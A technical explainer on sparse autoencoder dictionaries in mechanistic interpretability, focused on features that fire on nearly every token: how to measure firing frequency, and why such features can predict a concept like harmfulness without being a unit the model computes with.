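# Always-active features in sparse dictionaries: why they can predict a concept without being a mechanistic unit

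## What a sparse dictionary is, and three claims made about its features

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, called features (or "latents" in many papers), that researchers use to rewrite a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few features at a time. This is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs the activations of the first. Most features are zero on most inputs, but a small number are active on a tenth or even half of all text, and a few are active on nearly all of it. Such a feature can still separate examples of a concept, such as harmful requests, from everything else. This does not show that the network uses the feature in its computation, which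 is harder to establish.

### Tokens, the residual stream and mixed neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes the vector at each position separately. Each of these sublayers adds its output to the current vector, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of all earlier contributions (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). This sum is called the residual stream, and most of the dictionaries in this literature decompose it.

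A single neuron is easiest to interpret when it responds to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

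Superposition is the leading explanation for this. The hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, which is a combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many combinations. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once, so the hypothesis depends on properties being rare. A toy network with two dimensions and five properties to store learned to represent only the two most important when all five were common, but represented more of them when they were rare.

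### The equations

Write x for an activation vector of n numbers and M for the number of features, with M much larger than n. An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of x with that feature's row of W_enc and adds a bias. The result is the pre-activation. The function σ then sets low pre-activations to zero, and what survives is the feature's activation, which is never negative. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's decoder direction (its column of W_dec), sums the results and adds the fixed vector b_dec. Training minimises the reconstruction error together with some constraint on how many features may be active, typically in the form

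‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

where S is a sparsity penalty and λ its weight. The standard measure of the outcome is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

Architectures differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. An L1 dictionary, the type Bricken and colleagues trained, penalises the sum of all activations. A TopK dictionary keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to GPT-4 with up to 16 million features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder in two, so that a gate determines which features fire and a separate path sets their strength. The penalty applies only to the gate. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced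 the JumpReLU dictionary, in which each feature has its own threshold. Activations below the threshold are set to zero, those above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts the active features directly.

The later designs all address a defect in the L1 penalty, which weakens features that should be active. If a single feature with strength f has to rebuild the value 1, and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. This is smallest at f = 1/2, which is half the true strength.

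A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, instead of reconstructing its own input as an SAE does. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than a state. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly rated 50 features from each type of dictionary in Pythia-410M and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

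### A reconstruction in three dimensions

Suppose each activation vector has three numbers and the dictionary has four features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the biases are zero, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 4.5 for features 1 to 3 and 1 for feature 4. The results for three tokens are as follows.

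| Activation x | Pre-activations | Feature activations | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 2) | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 5, 2 | (3, 4, 2) | 0 |
| (5, 0, 7) | 5, 0, 3, 7 | 5, 0, 0, 7 | (5, 0, 7) | 0 |
| (3.2, 4.1, 4) | 3.2, 4.1, 5.2, 4 | 0, 0, 5.2, 4 | (3.12, 4.16, 4) | 0.01 |

On the first token, feature 3 contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) and feature 4 contributes (0, 0, 2). With the thresholds, L0 is 2 on every token. Without them, all four features would fire on the first token, and the sum would include the same content twice because some of their directions overlap. The result would be (6, 8, 2), with a squared error of 25.

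Feature 4 fires on every token, at strengths of 2, 7 and 4. Whether it fires therefore doesn't distinguish the tokens, but how strongly it fires does.

### Prediction, meaning and mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds that a feature is stronger on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The researcher might conclude that the feature predicts harmfulness, that it means harmfulness, or that it is a mechanistic unit, meaning a single quantity that the model itself computes and uses, so that changing it alone has a specific and repeatable effect. Papers often slip from one of these claims to the next. A household barometer illustrates the difference. A falling needle predicts rain, but it indicates air pressure, and pushing it back up by hand does not stop the rain. A barometer also always shows some reading, so only the level of the reading is informative.

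The easiest claim to support is that a feature predicts a concept. This requires labelled examples and a score on examples not used to choose the feature. The choice of score matters for features that fire often. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data with known answers, treats each feature as a yes-or-no classifier and counts any activation above zero as a yes. It then computes precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which the feature fires). An always-active feature gets nearly perfect recall on such a test, and precision close to the concept's base rate, whatever it encodes. Gao and colleagues instead fitted a one-variable logistic classifier to each feature's pre-activation on 61 labelled tasks and recorded the best feature for each task. This method takes into account how strongly the feature responds, but they conceded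 that it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural to look for.

To show that a feature means a concept, a researcher has to find out what else makes it fire. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this by hand for a set of features in Llama 3.1 8B. One was labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fired on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. It would probably have scored well on a test set of ordinary sentences about drinking coffee. Such labels usually come from a second language model that is given the text on which the feature fires, so they are guesses about what activates the feature and don't describe its effects.

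Some concepts may not correspond to any single feature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) makes this point about grammatical categories, which combine lexical, morphological, syntactic and distributional properties.

Testing the mechanistic claim, that the model uses a feature in its computation, requires intervention, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that features are usually read this way. The natural test is to remove a feature and measure the damage, but damage alone is weak evidence. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization. Removing a single feature could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 17%. Yet of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm, an average of 47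 had no counterpart in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Those 47 look more like accidents of one training run than quantities belonging to GPT-2. Removing them damages the rebuilt activation, which depends on them, but the original model never contained that particular set of pieces.

Ronge and colleagues borrow a definition that combines two of the claims. Under it, part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. This is a reasonable standard for the word "represents", but it is less useful for diagnosis, because a feature can meet one condition and fail the other, and the two failures call for different remedies.

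### Why rare firing seemed to join the claims

*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, made the original case for sparse features using a deliberately small model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The team trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued from superposition, the idea that the network stores many rare properties in overlapping directions. If it does, recovering those properties means finding more unknowns than there are measurements, which is impossible in general but possible if only a few of the unknowns are active at a time. By this argument, a dictionary that finds such a solution should contain the network's own variables, and each of them should be specific because it is rare.

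"Towards Monosemanticity" also tested a handful of features for specificity (when the feature is on, the context is usually present), sensitivity (when the context is present, the feature is usually on) and downstream effect. The best-known case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Setting the feature to zero worsened the model's predictions of Arabic tokens. A feature found in a separately trained copy of the model has activations that correlate with this one's at 0.91.

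The effect on predictions matters most for the mechanistic claim. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that features learned from activations could reflect structure in the training text and play no part in what the network does. The autoencoder never sees the model's output during training, so a feature's sensible effect on that output is independent evidence that the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues also said they had picked these features for ease of analysis, and they remained agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features.

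In that example, prediction, meaning and effect all agree, and much of that agreement depends on the feature firing rarely. Let p be the share of tokens that belong to the concept and q the feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. The feature cannot fire on more of the concept's tokens than exist, so the concept accounts for at most p/q of all firings. Learning that the feature has fired can therefore multiply the concept's probability by at most 1/q.

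For the Arabic feature the multiplier is 81/0.13, or about 620, which requires that the feature fire on no more than about 0.16% of tokens. The multiplier can be at most 10 for a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, 2 for one that fires on half of them, and 1.11 for one that fires on 90%. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) also takes the overall firing rate into account when it matches features to groups of similar tokens in Pythia-70M. One feature counts as a match because it fires on 93.3% of the tokens in its group but only 4.3% of tokens overall. If it fired on 93% of all tokens, the 93.3% figure would not be evidence of a match.

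When a feature is always active, the fact that it fired doesn't show that anything specific is present. The strength of its activation may still track a concept. But the argument that the feature is likely to be one of the network's variables no longer applies, because it assumes that those variables are usually absent. An always-active feature could be a real continuous quantity that every prediction needs, such as a token's position in its sentence. It could equally be a blend of many rare properties, or an arbitrary share of a large component common to all activations.

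### Dense features and always-active features

Researchers usually call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) use this threshold for Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, and describe the dense features as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens. They found functional roles for some, but fewer than half, of these features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same threshold in *Jumping Ahead*. In a JumpReLU dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 0.06% (fewer than 80 features) exceeded it. A dictionary can contain a few such features and still meet a sparsity constraint, because a feature that fires on every token adds only one to L0, which may be near 100.

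Always-active features need a stricter cut-off, so this report uses a working threshold of 90% of tokens in a stated corpus. The definition includes the corpus because firing frequency is always estimated from a sample of text. The threshold follows Ronge and colleagues, who called features above 90% in Llama 3.1 8B "hyperactive". The most frequent of the six they list fires on 96.67% of tokens, and its automatically generated label is "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts".

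The ceiling of 1/q falls smoothly as features fire more often, so neither threshold marks a natural break. The difference between them still affects how to interpret the evidence. A researcher can compare text where a feature fires with text where it doesn't if it fires on 30% of tokens, but a feature that fires on 97% leaves very few tokens where it is off.

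## Measuring how often a feature fires

A feature's firing frequency depends on the text it is measured on and the rule for counting a firing. The same feature can be sparse on web text but always active on chat prompts, or sparse when counted per token but always active when counted per prompt. A frequency therefore means little unless the researcher also states the text and the counting rule.

### The procedure

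The estimate is a count. For feature i and a sample of N tokens,

p_i = (1/N) Σ 1[f_i(x) > ε]

where the sum runs over the tokens, 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ε is zero or a very small number. The steps are:

1. Choose a reference corpus, and record its name, its size and the length of its texts.
2. Run the model and the encoder on it, leaving out padding and start tokens.
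3. Compute p_i for every feature in the dictionary.
4. Plot a histogram of log10 p_i.
5. Count the features above 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%.

Padding is filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. If it takes up 30% of positions and a feature never fires there, a true frequency of 95% is measured as 66.5%. Start tokens cause a different problem, because the activation vector at the first position can be abnormally large. For this reason, in a review of circuit-tracing research by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put an extra token in front of every GPT-2 prompt and left it out of their analysis. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) excluded the markers for the beginning and end of a text when they trained *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary trained without these tokens may not represent them well, so its firings on them are hard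 to interpret.

The frequencies of all features add up to L0, so their mean is L0 divided by the number of features. This is a useful check on the code. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.0078 for a TopK dictionary with 4,096 features and k = 32, which is 32/4096. The mean would be the same if one of those features fired on every token, so it can't reveal always-active features.

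What counts as an unusual firing rate depends on the mean. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000 for *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. With 4,096 features and an L0 of 1,000, the average feature would fire on 24% of tokens, so the 10% cut-off would no longer identify unusually active features.

### Reading the histogram

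The far left of the histogram holds the dead features, which never fired in the sample. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so plotting code usually adds a tiny constant, and the dead features appear as an artificial spike. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a dictionary of 16,384 features for a one-layer model, where the spike is at −6.5. About 60% of the features formed a separate hump below a frequency of 10⁻⁴. Without them, the reconstruction still preserved 91% of the model's predictive performance, down from 92%.

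A hump of rarely firing features matters here mainly because it changes the denominator. If 60% of a dictionary hardly ever fires, the dense features' share of the remaining features is two and a half times their share of the whole. Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the sample size. A feature with a true frequency of one in a million has a 37% chance of never firing in a million independent tokens. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of each feature's density during training, which gives earlier warning than recording when the feature last fired. The same average would also reveal a feature whose density is rising towards 100%.

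Ordinary features lie in the middle of the plot. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a mean frequency of 0.44% for features that reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start, and 0.18% for those that don't. These means are −2.4 and −2.7 on the logarithmic axis.

The logarithmic scale compresses the right-hand end of the histogram, where the features that matter here lie. The cut-offs of 10%, 50% and 90% fall at −1, −0.30 and −0.05, and with bins 0.1 wide, the last bin holds everything from 79% to 100%. The counts in step 5 avoid this problem, as does a second histogram, of log10(1 − p_i), on which 90%, 99% and 99.9% fall at −1, −2 and −3.

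### The choice of corpus

A feature that responds to the layout of a conversation might fire on 4% of tokens in web text and 99% of tokens in prompts formatted for a chat model. If a share w of the tokens in a mixture comes from chat and the rest from web text, the feature's frequency is 0.04 + 0.95w. It passes the 10% cut-off when chat makes up 6.3% of the mixture, and the 90% cut-off when chat makes up 90.5%. Someone studying harmful requests to a chat model should compute the frequency on both kinds of text, because the labelled examples will be chat prompts, while published frequencies mostly come from general text.

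A single study can measure density on different corpora. Sun and colleagues took the densities of their Gemma 2 2B dictionaries from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, but measured their own TopK dictionaries on 100 million tokens of C4, a web corpus. A feature close to the 10% threshold could be dense on one corpus and not on the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes each feature's firing frequency separately for each language and looks for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. Pooling the languages could hide such features, because a feature that fires on 60% of tokens in one of ten equally large corpora, and never in the other nine, has an overall frequency of only 6%.

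The same paper measures how unevenly a feature's firing is spread across languages by computing the entropy of its per-language frequencies. Low entropy means that one or a few languages account for most of the firing. Entropy doesn't depend on the overall firing rate, so a feature that fires on 97% of tokens in every language gets the same maximum entropy as one that fires on 0.01%. The frequencies themselves therefore have to be reported too.

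### Counting prompts instead of tokens

Labels usually apply to whole prompts: a request is harmful, but its seventh token is not. Researchers therefore often reduce each feature to one value per prompt by taking its maximum over the tokens. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it fires at least once in an n-token prompt with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

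If a feature fires independently on each token with probability p = 0.05, the chance that it fires at least once in a text of n = 50 tokens is 92%. A feature that is silent on 95% of tokens therefore passes the cut-off for an always-active feature. Taking the average activation instead of the maximum doesn't help, because activations are never negative and so the average is above zero whenever the maximum is.

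Prompt length changes the result too. With 20 tokens, the same feature fires in 64% of prompts. If the harmful prompts in a data set are 50 tokens long and the harmless ones 20, the feature will seem to respond to harmfulness when the difference is due only to length. Including the start token by mistake distorts the result even more. A feature that fires only on that token has a frequency of 2% per token in 50-token prompts, but 100% per prompt.

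Firings tend to come in runs, which lowers the share of prompts in which a feature fires, because a second firing in the same prompt adds nothing to the count. If the 5% feature switches on and off in blocks of ten tokens, a 50-token prompt contains five independent blocks, and the feature fires in 23% of prompts. If it stays either on or off for a whole prompt, it fires in only 5%. Sun and colleagues found dense features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long consecutive stretches of text, so the independence formula can be far off. Counting prompts directly is better, and the formula should be used only for comparison.

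*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona using sparse autoencoders, measures feature density both at chat-format boundary tokens, which occur once per sample, and at "you" and "I", which can occur several times. For the repeated words, it takes the feature's maximum activation across occurrences, and notes that this raises the feature's density. Densities at "I" and at a boundary token are therefore not comparable.

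Another option is to count firings at only one position in each text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used the last token of 2,048 passages from Wikitext-103, each 48 tokens long, and dropped features that fired almost never or almost always. Fixed-length passages remove the effect of length. On chat prompts, though, the last token is often the same formatting marker every time, and a feature that responds to that marker would have a firing rate of 100%.

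### What counts as a firing

Duan set ε at 10⁻⁶, which filters out little more than rounding noise. In a dictionary with a plain ReLU encoder, which lets any positive value through, the choice of ε can greatly change the measured firing rate. A feature might exceed zero on 95% of tokens but exceed a hundredth of its own maximum on only 40%. Reporting both figures would show that most of its firings are weak. In a JumpReLU dictionary, every nonzero activation is above the feature's learned threshold, so any ε below that threshold gives the same count.

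How often a feature fires depends partly on its learned threshold. If feature 4 in the earlier worked example had a threshold of 3 instead of 1, it would have fired on two of the three tokens rather than all three, even though the values compared with the threshold would be the same.

A TopK dictionary keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a feature's frequency depends partly on how strong the others are. Suppose k = 2 and a feature has a pre-activation of 3 on every token. It drops to zero whenever two other features exceed 3. After training, He and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that k features fire on average. Whether a feature fires then doesn't depend on the others. With a threshold of 2.5, the feature in this example would fire on every token. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch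 instead of to each token, so a frequency measured under that rule can even depend on which other texts are in the batch. Anyone who reports a frequency for one of these dictionaries should say which rule they used.

Firing frequency is also measured per dictionary feature, and a feature may capture only part of a signal in the model. *Many Are My Names* uses a threshold of only 40% of samples for its boundary-token features because dictionaries often split one property among several features, and it assumes 2.5 features per property. A signal present in every sample could then appear as two or three features that each fire in about 40% of samples. An antipodal pair, two features that point in nearly opposite directions, can also split one constant signal between them.

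### Sampling error

If tokens were independent, the standard error of a frequency would be √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.95 and 10,000 tokens, this is 0.002. But activations at different positions in a document are highly correlated, as He and colleagues note. This correlation multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ for documents of m tokens, where ρ is the correlation between firings in the same document. With 100-token documents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 50.

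The 10,000 tokens then give only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 0.015. The 95% interval runs from roughly 92% to 98%, whereas the independence formula gives 94.6% to 95.4%. If a feature measured 91% in the same sample, its true rate could be above or below the 90% line. Adding documents reduces the standard error more than using longer ones. Resampling whole documents with replacement and recomputing p_i each time gives a standard error without estimating ρ.

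### Frequency with and without the concept

The overall frequency should stand beside two others: the frequency a on tokens where the concept is present and the frequency b on tokens where it is absent. If the concept covers a share π of the tokens,

p = πa + (1 − π)b

Suppose a concept covers 1% of tokens. A feature that fires on all of those tokens and on 4% of the rest has an overall frequency of 4.96%. A feature that fires on 5% of tokens whether or not the concept is present has nearly the same frequency but carries no information about the concept.

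For an always-active feature, the limits on a and b depend on how common the concept is. If p is 97% and the concept covers half the tokens, a and b can differ by at most 6 percentage points. If the concept covers only 1% of tokens, a can be anything from 0 to 100%, because the 3% of tokens on which the feature is silent could include every instance of the concept. An overall frequency of 97% therefore doesn't show that the feature ever fires on a concept this rare.

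When a feature fires on almost every token, its silence can be more informative than its firing. If a feature fires on 99% of the concept's tokens and 95% of the others, firing is only 1.04 times as likely when the concept is present, while silence is five times as likely when the concept is absent. Because silence is rare, estimating that second ratio requires a large sample.

In one *SAEBench* test, Karvonen and colleagues try to make a model unlearn hazardous biology. They select features by comparing how often each one fires on biology-related text and on WikiText, then push the selected features to negative values whenever they fire. A feature that fires on nearly every token of both corpora would not stand out in this comparison, even if it fired much more strongly on the biology text.

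A firing frequency of 5% can come from one very common word or from thousands of different ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* separates these cases by measuring the entropy of the vocabulary items at the positions where a feature is active. The entropy is low when a few items account for most of the firings.

### What public tools report

Neuronpedia shows an activation density on its feature pages. For one feature of a layer-7 transcoder for Qwen3-4B, the density is 0.001%. The feature's dashboard is based on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each from a version of the Pile, a large general text collection. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so the feature fired on roughly 21 of them.

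A sample of this size is large enough for always-active features. Even if the feature were active on either every token of a prompt or none, a frequency of 95% would have a standard error of only 0.0017. The choice of text is a bigger limitation. The density is for general documents rather than chat prompts, and the passages are short compared with the transcoder's context size, which the same page lists as 8,192 tokens. The density listed on such a page would be too low for a feature that becomes active only late in a long document.

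Karvonen and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise only for sparsity and reconstruction may overlook uninterpretable high-frequency features. But none of the eight metrics in their benchmark directly measures how often a feature fires, so a good score doesn't rule such features out.

Attribution graphs show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that draws these graphs and prunes them by influence. The user sets the share of total influence to keep, such as 0.8 for the features and 0.95 for the connections between them. The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* has fields for a feature's influence and activation, but none for its density. Pruning by influence keeps an always-active feature if its effect is large, so readers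 have to check densities on the feature pages.

Researchers can also set their own density limit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which built attribution graphs for nine transcoders, accepted only targets with a density below 10⁻⁴, one thousandth of the usual 10% cut-off for dense features.

### Four invented features

The features in this table are invented. The chat corpus has equal numbers of tokens from harmful and harmless requests, so a feature's frequency on it is the average of the last two columns. The passage column gives the share of 50-token passages of web text in which the feature fires at least once. All other figures are shares of tokens.

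| Feature | Web text | Web passages | Chat | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 81% | 35% | 52% | 18% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| C | 5% | 91% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| D | 96% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 96% |

Feature A is dense on both corpora but not always active. It fires nearly three times as often on harmful requests as on harmless ones, so its firing carries some information.

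Feature B is sparse on web text but always active on chat. It fires equally often on both kinds of request, so it probably responds to the chat format. Its firings on web text come in long runs. It fires on 4% of web tokens but in only 6% of passages, whereas independent firings at the same rate would have reached 87% of passages.

Feature C is sparse on both corpora. Its 91% figure comes from counting passages instead of tokens, and is close to the 92% expected if the feature fired independently on each token.

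Feature D is always-active on both corpora. It is only 1.02 times as likely to fire on a harmful request as on a harmless one, so if it predicts harmfulness well, it must do so through the strength of its activation, which the table doesn't record.

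## Why training produces features that fire on most inputs

Common sparsity constraints limit how many features are active on an average token, but not how often any one feature is active. Training can therefore produce a feature that fires on half of all tokens, or on nearly all of them, if this helps reconstruct the activations. Researchers disagree about whether such features are accidents of training or reflect structure in the model's activations. Most of the evidence comes from features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B.

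### A limit on the average

An L0 penalty charges a fixed amount, λ, for each feature that is active on a token. The firing frequencies p_i of all M features add up to the average L0, so the average penalty is

λ Σ p_i = λ M p̄

where p̄ is the mean firing frequency. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that this penalty depends only on the mean and ignores how widely the frequencies spread around it. The same is true of a TopK dictionary, where k fixes the total. The table shows four ways for 16,384 features to reach an L0 of 100, which gives each token 100 places to fill on average.

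| Frequent features | Places they use | Mean frequency of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61% |
| 50 features at 50% | 25 | 0.46% |
| 10 features at 95% | 9.5 | 0.55% |
| 100 features at 100% | 100 | 0% |

All four arrangements incur the same penalty. The last would reconstruct the activations poorly because it uses the same 100 directions for every token, but only the reconstruction error would count against it. In the second, 0.3% of the dictionary fills a quarter of the places, and each of the other features fires only slightly less often as a result.

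Whether a feature should fire on a given token also doesn't depend on how often it fires on other tokens. Suppose an activation has a component of size s along some direction, and that this direction is perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Leaving the component out adds s² to the squared error, while including it adds λ to the sparsity penalty, so the feature should fire whenever s² is greater than λ. If nearly every token has a component larger than √λ along that direction, the best feature for it is active on nearly every token.

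A dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because feature activations are never negative. If the quantity follows a normal distribution around zero, and the dictionary ignores values within half a standard deviation of zero, each feature fires on 31% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found many of these antipodal pairs, whose features point in nearly opposite directions, in Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by multiplying the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, which gives a score near 1 when the features are almost opposite in both. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those firing on more than 30% of tokens.

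According to the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two features in a pair never fire on the same token. Their frequencies therefore add up to at most 100%, so if one feature fires on 97% of tokens, its partner can fire on at most 3%. This means that pairs of two dense features can't explain always-active features.

### Charging for strength or for information

An L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so a feature that is strong on every token adds a lot to the loss. With λ = 1, the penalty shrinks every activation by 1/2, as in the earlier example, so a component of size s adds s − 1/4 to the loss. A component of size 10 adds 9.75, compared with 0.75 for a component of size 1. An L0 penalty with the same λ adds 1 for either.

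L1 doesn't rule out always-active features, since representing a component still lowers the total loss whenever s is greater than 1/2. But it favors arrangements with a smaller sum of strengths, which L0 may not. In the earlier worked example, feature 4 fired on three tokens with strengths of 2, 7 and 4. Suppose the decoder's fixed vector b_dec, which neither penalty applies to, supplied 0.5 of this component. The strengths would fall to 1.5, 6.5 and 3.5, and their sum from 13 to 11.5, which would lower the L1 penalty. The L0 penalty would stay the same because the feature would still fire three times. It would fall only if b_dec supplied enough of the component to silence the feature on at least one token.

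An always-active feature could therefore represent the part of a component that b_dec leaves out. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, Sun and colleagues found a group of dense features whose decoder directions align closely with b_dec. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that dense features are unusually similar to it. A shared component would produce this alignment, but the alignment alone doesn't establish that explanation.

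A third way to measure the cost of a feature is to count the bits needed to transmit its activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary with the shortest description among those that rebuild the activations equally well. Signalling whether a feature is on takes, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. This is the same for p and 1 − p, so a feature that always fires is as cheap to signal as one that never does: both cost nothing, because the receiver already knows the answer. When a feature is on, its strength takes further bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits per non-zero value in their GPT-2 example.

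The paper doesn't discuss always-active features, but its description-length formula can be applied to them. At 7 bits per value, a feature that fires on 0.46% of tokens takes about 16 bits per firing, most of which encode when it fires. A feature that fires on 50% of tokens takes 9 bits per firing, and one that fires on 97% takes 7.2. An L0 penalty is the same for every firing, so replacing it with description length would lower the penalty per firing for frequent features relative to rare ones.

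Recording the strength of each active feature still adds to the description's length, which limits how many frequent features a short description can include. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits by comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The dictionary with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes. Dictionaries with a higher L0 had longer descriptions, and their features looked like small patches of digits or dense patterns spread over the image.

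In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a commenter defended the ordinary L0 penalty by citing its link to description length. The commenter argued that penalising the mean frequency at least relates to a coherent mathematical quantity, whereas the post's proposed penalty on the spread needs a separate justification. The authors agreed that their penalty might have the wrong target, but replied that improvised training methods often work well if researchers evaluate the results properly.

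### The June 2024 comparison

In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared TopK and Gated dictionaries with the standard type, which uses an L1 penalty. The team measured how the training method affects how often features fire, and presented the results as preliminary.

| Dictionary | L0 | Features above 1% | Features above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
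| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The contrast is clearest between the standard dictionary and TopK with k = 20, which has about half the L0 but four times as many features that fire on more than 1% of tokens. In the standard dictionary, an average of 38 features are active per token. The 13 features above 1% can account for at most 13 of these, and the 347 between 0.1% and 1% for at most another 3.5. At least 21 must therefore come from features that fire on less than 0.1% of tokens.

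At the 1% cut-off, the Gated dictionary has 8 dense features, compared with 13 in the standard dictionary. At 0.1%, it has nearly 14 times as many as the standard dictionary. Anthropic's claim that both TopK and Gated dictionaries have more dense features than the standard one therefore holds at 0.1% but is wrong for the Gated dictionary at 1%. Both cut-offs are well below the usual 10% threshold for a dense feature, so the table doesn't show how many of these features meet that threshold.

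In the text, a run with k = 100 had dozens of features that fired on more than 10% of inputs, and they seemed largely uninterpretable. Some runs with higher k also had several features that fired on 20% to 50% of inputs, with no clear explanation. Anthropic concluded that frequent features are a common result of methods that avoid L1's shrinking of activations, and that they are pathological at high L0 but not at low L0. An earlier experiment with a tanh penalty fits this account, since it also produced frequent features. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a very strong activation is little more than for a moderate one, much as under L0.

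The judgement about low L0 is based partly on a blind test in which the team rated 100 features for how consistent and how complex their firing patterns were, and found no discernible difference between the dictionaries. However, a random sample of that size would probably miss the most frequent features. If there were 54 such features in a dictionary of 256,000, the size of one k = 20 dictionary in the study, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic also looked separately at the most frequent features of that k = 20 dictionary, which was for an 18-layer model, and judged them acceptable.

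### When L0 is too low

Anthropic responded to the k = 100 result by recommending a lower L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the L0 of most published dictionaries is already too low. When more quantities are present on a token than the dictionary can activate features for, the dictionary can reduce its error by blending quantities that occur together.

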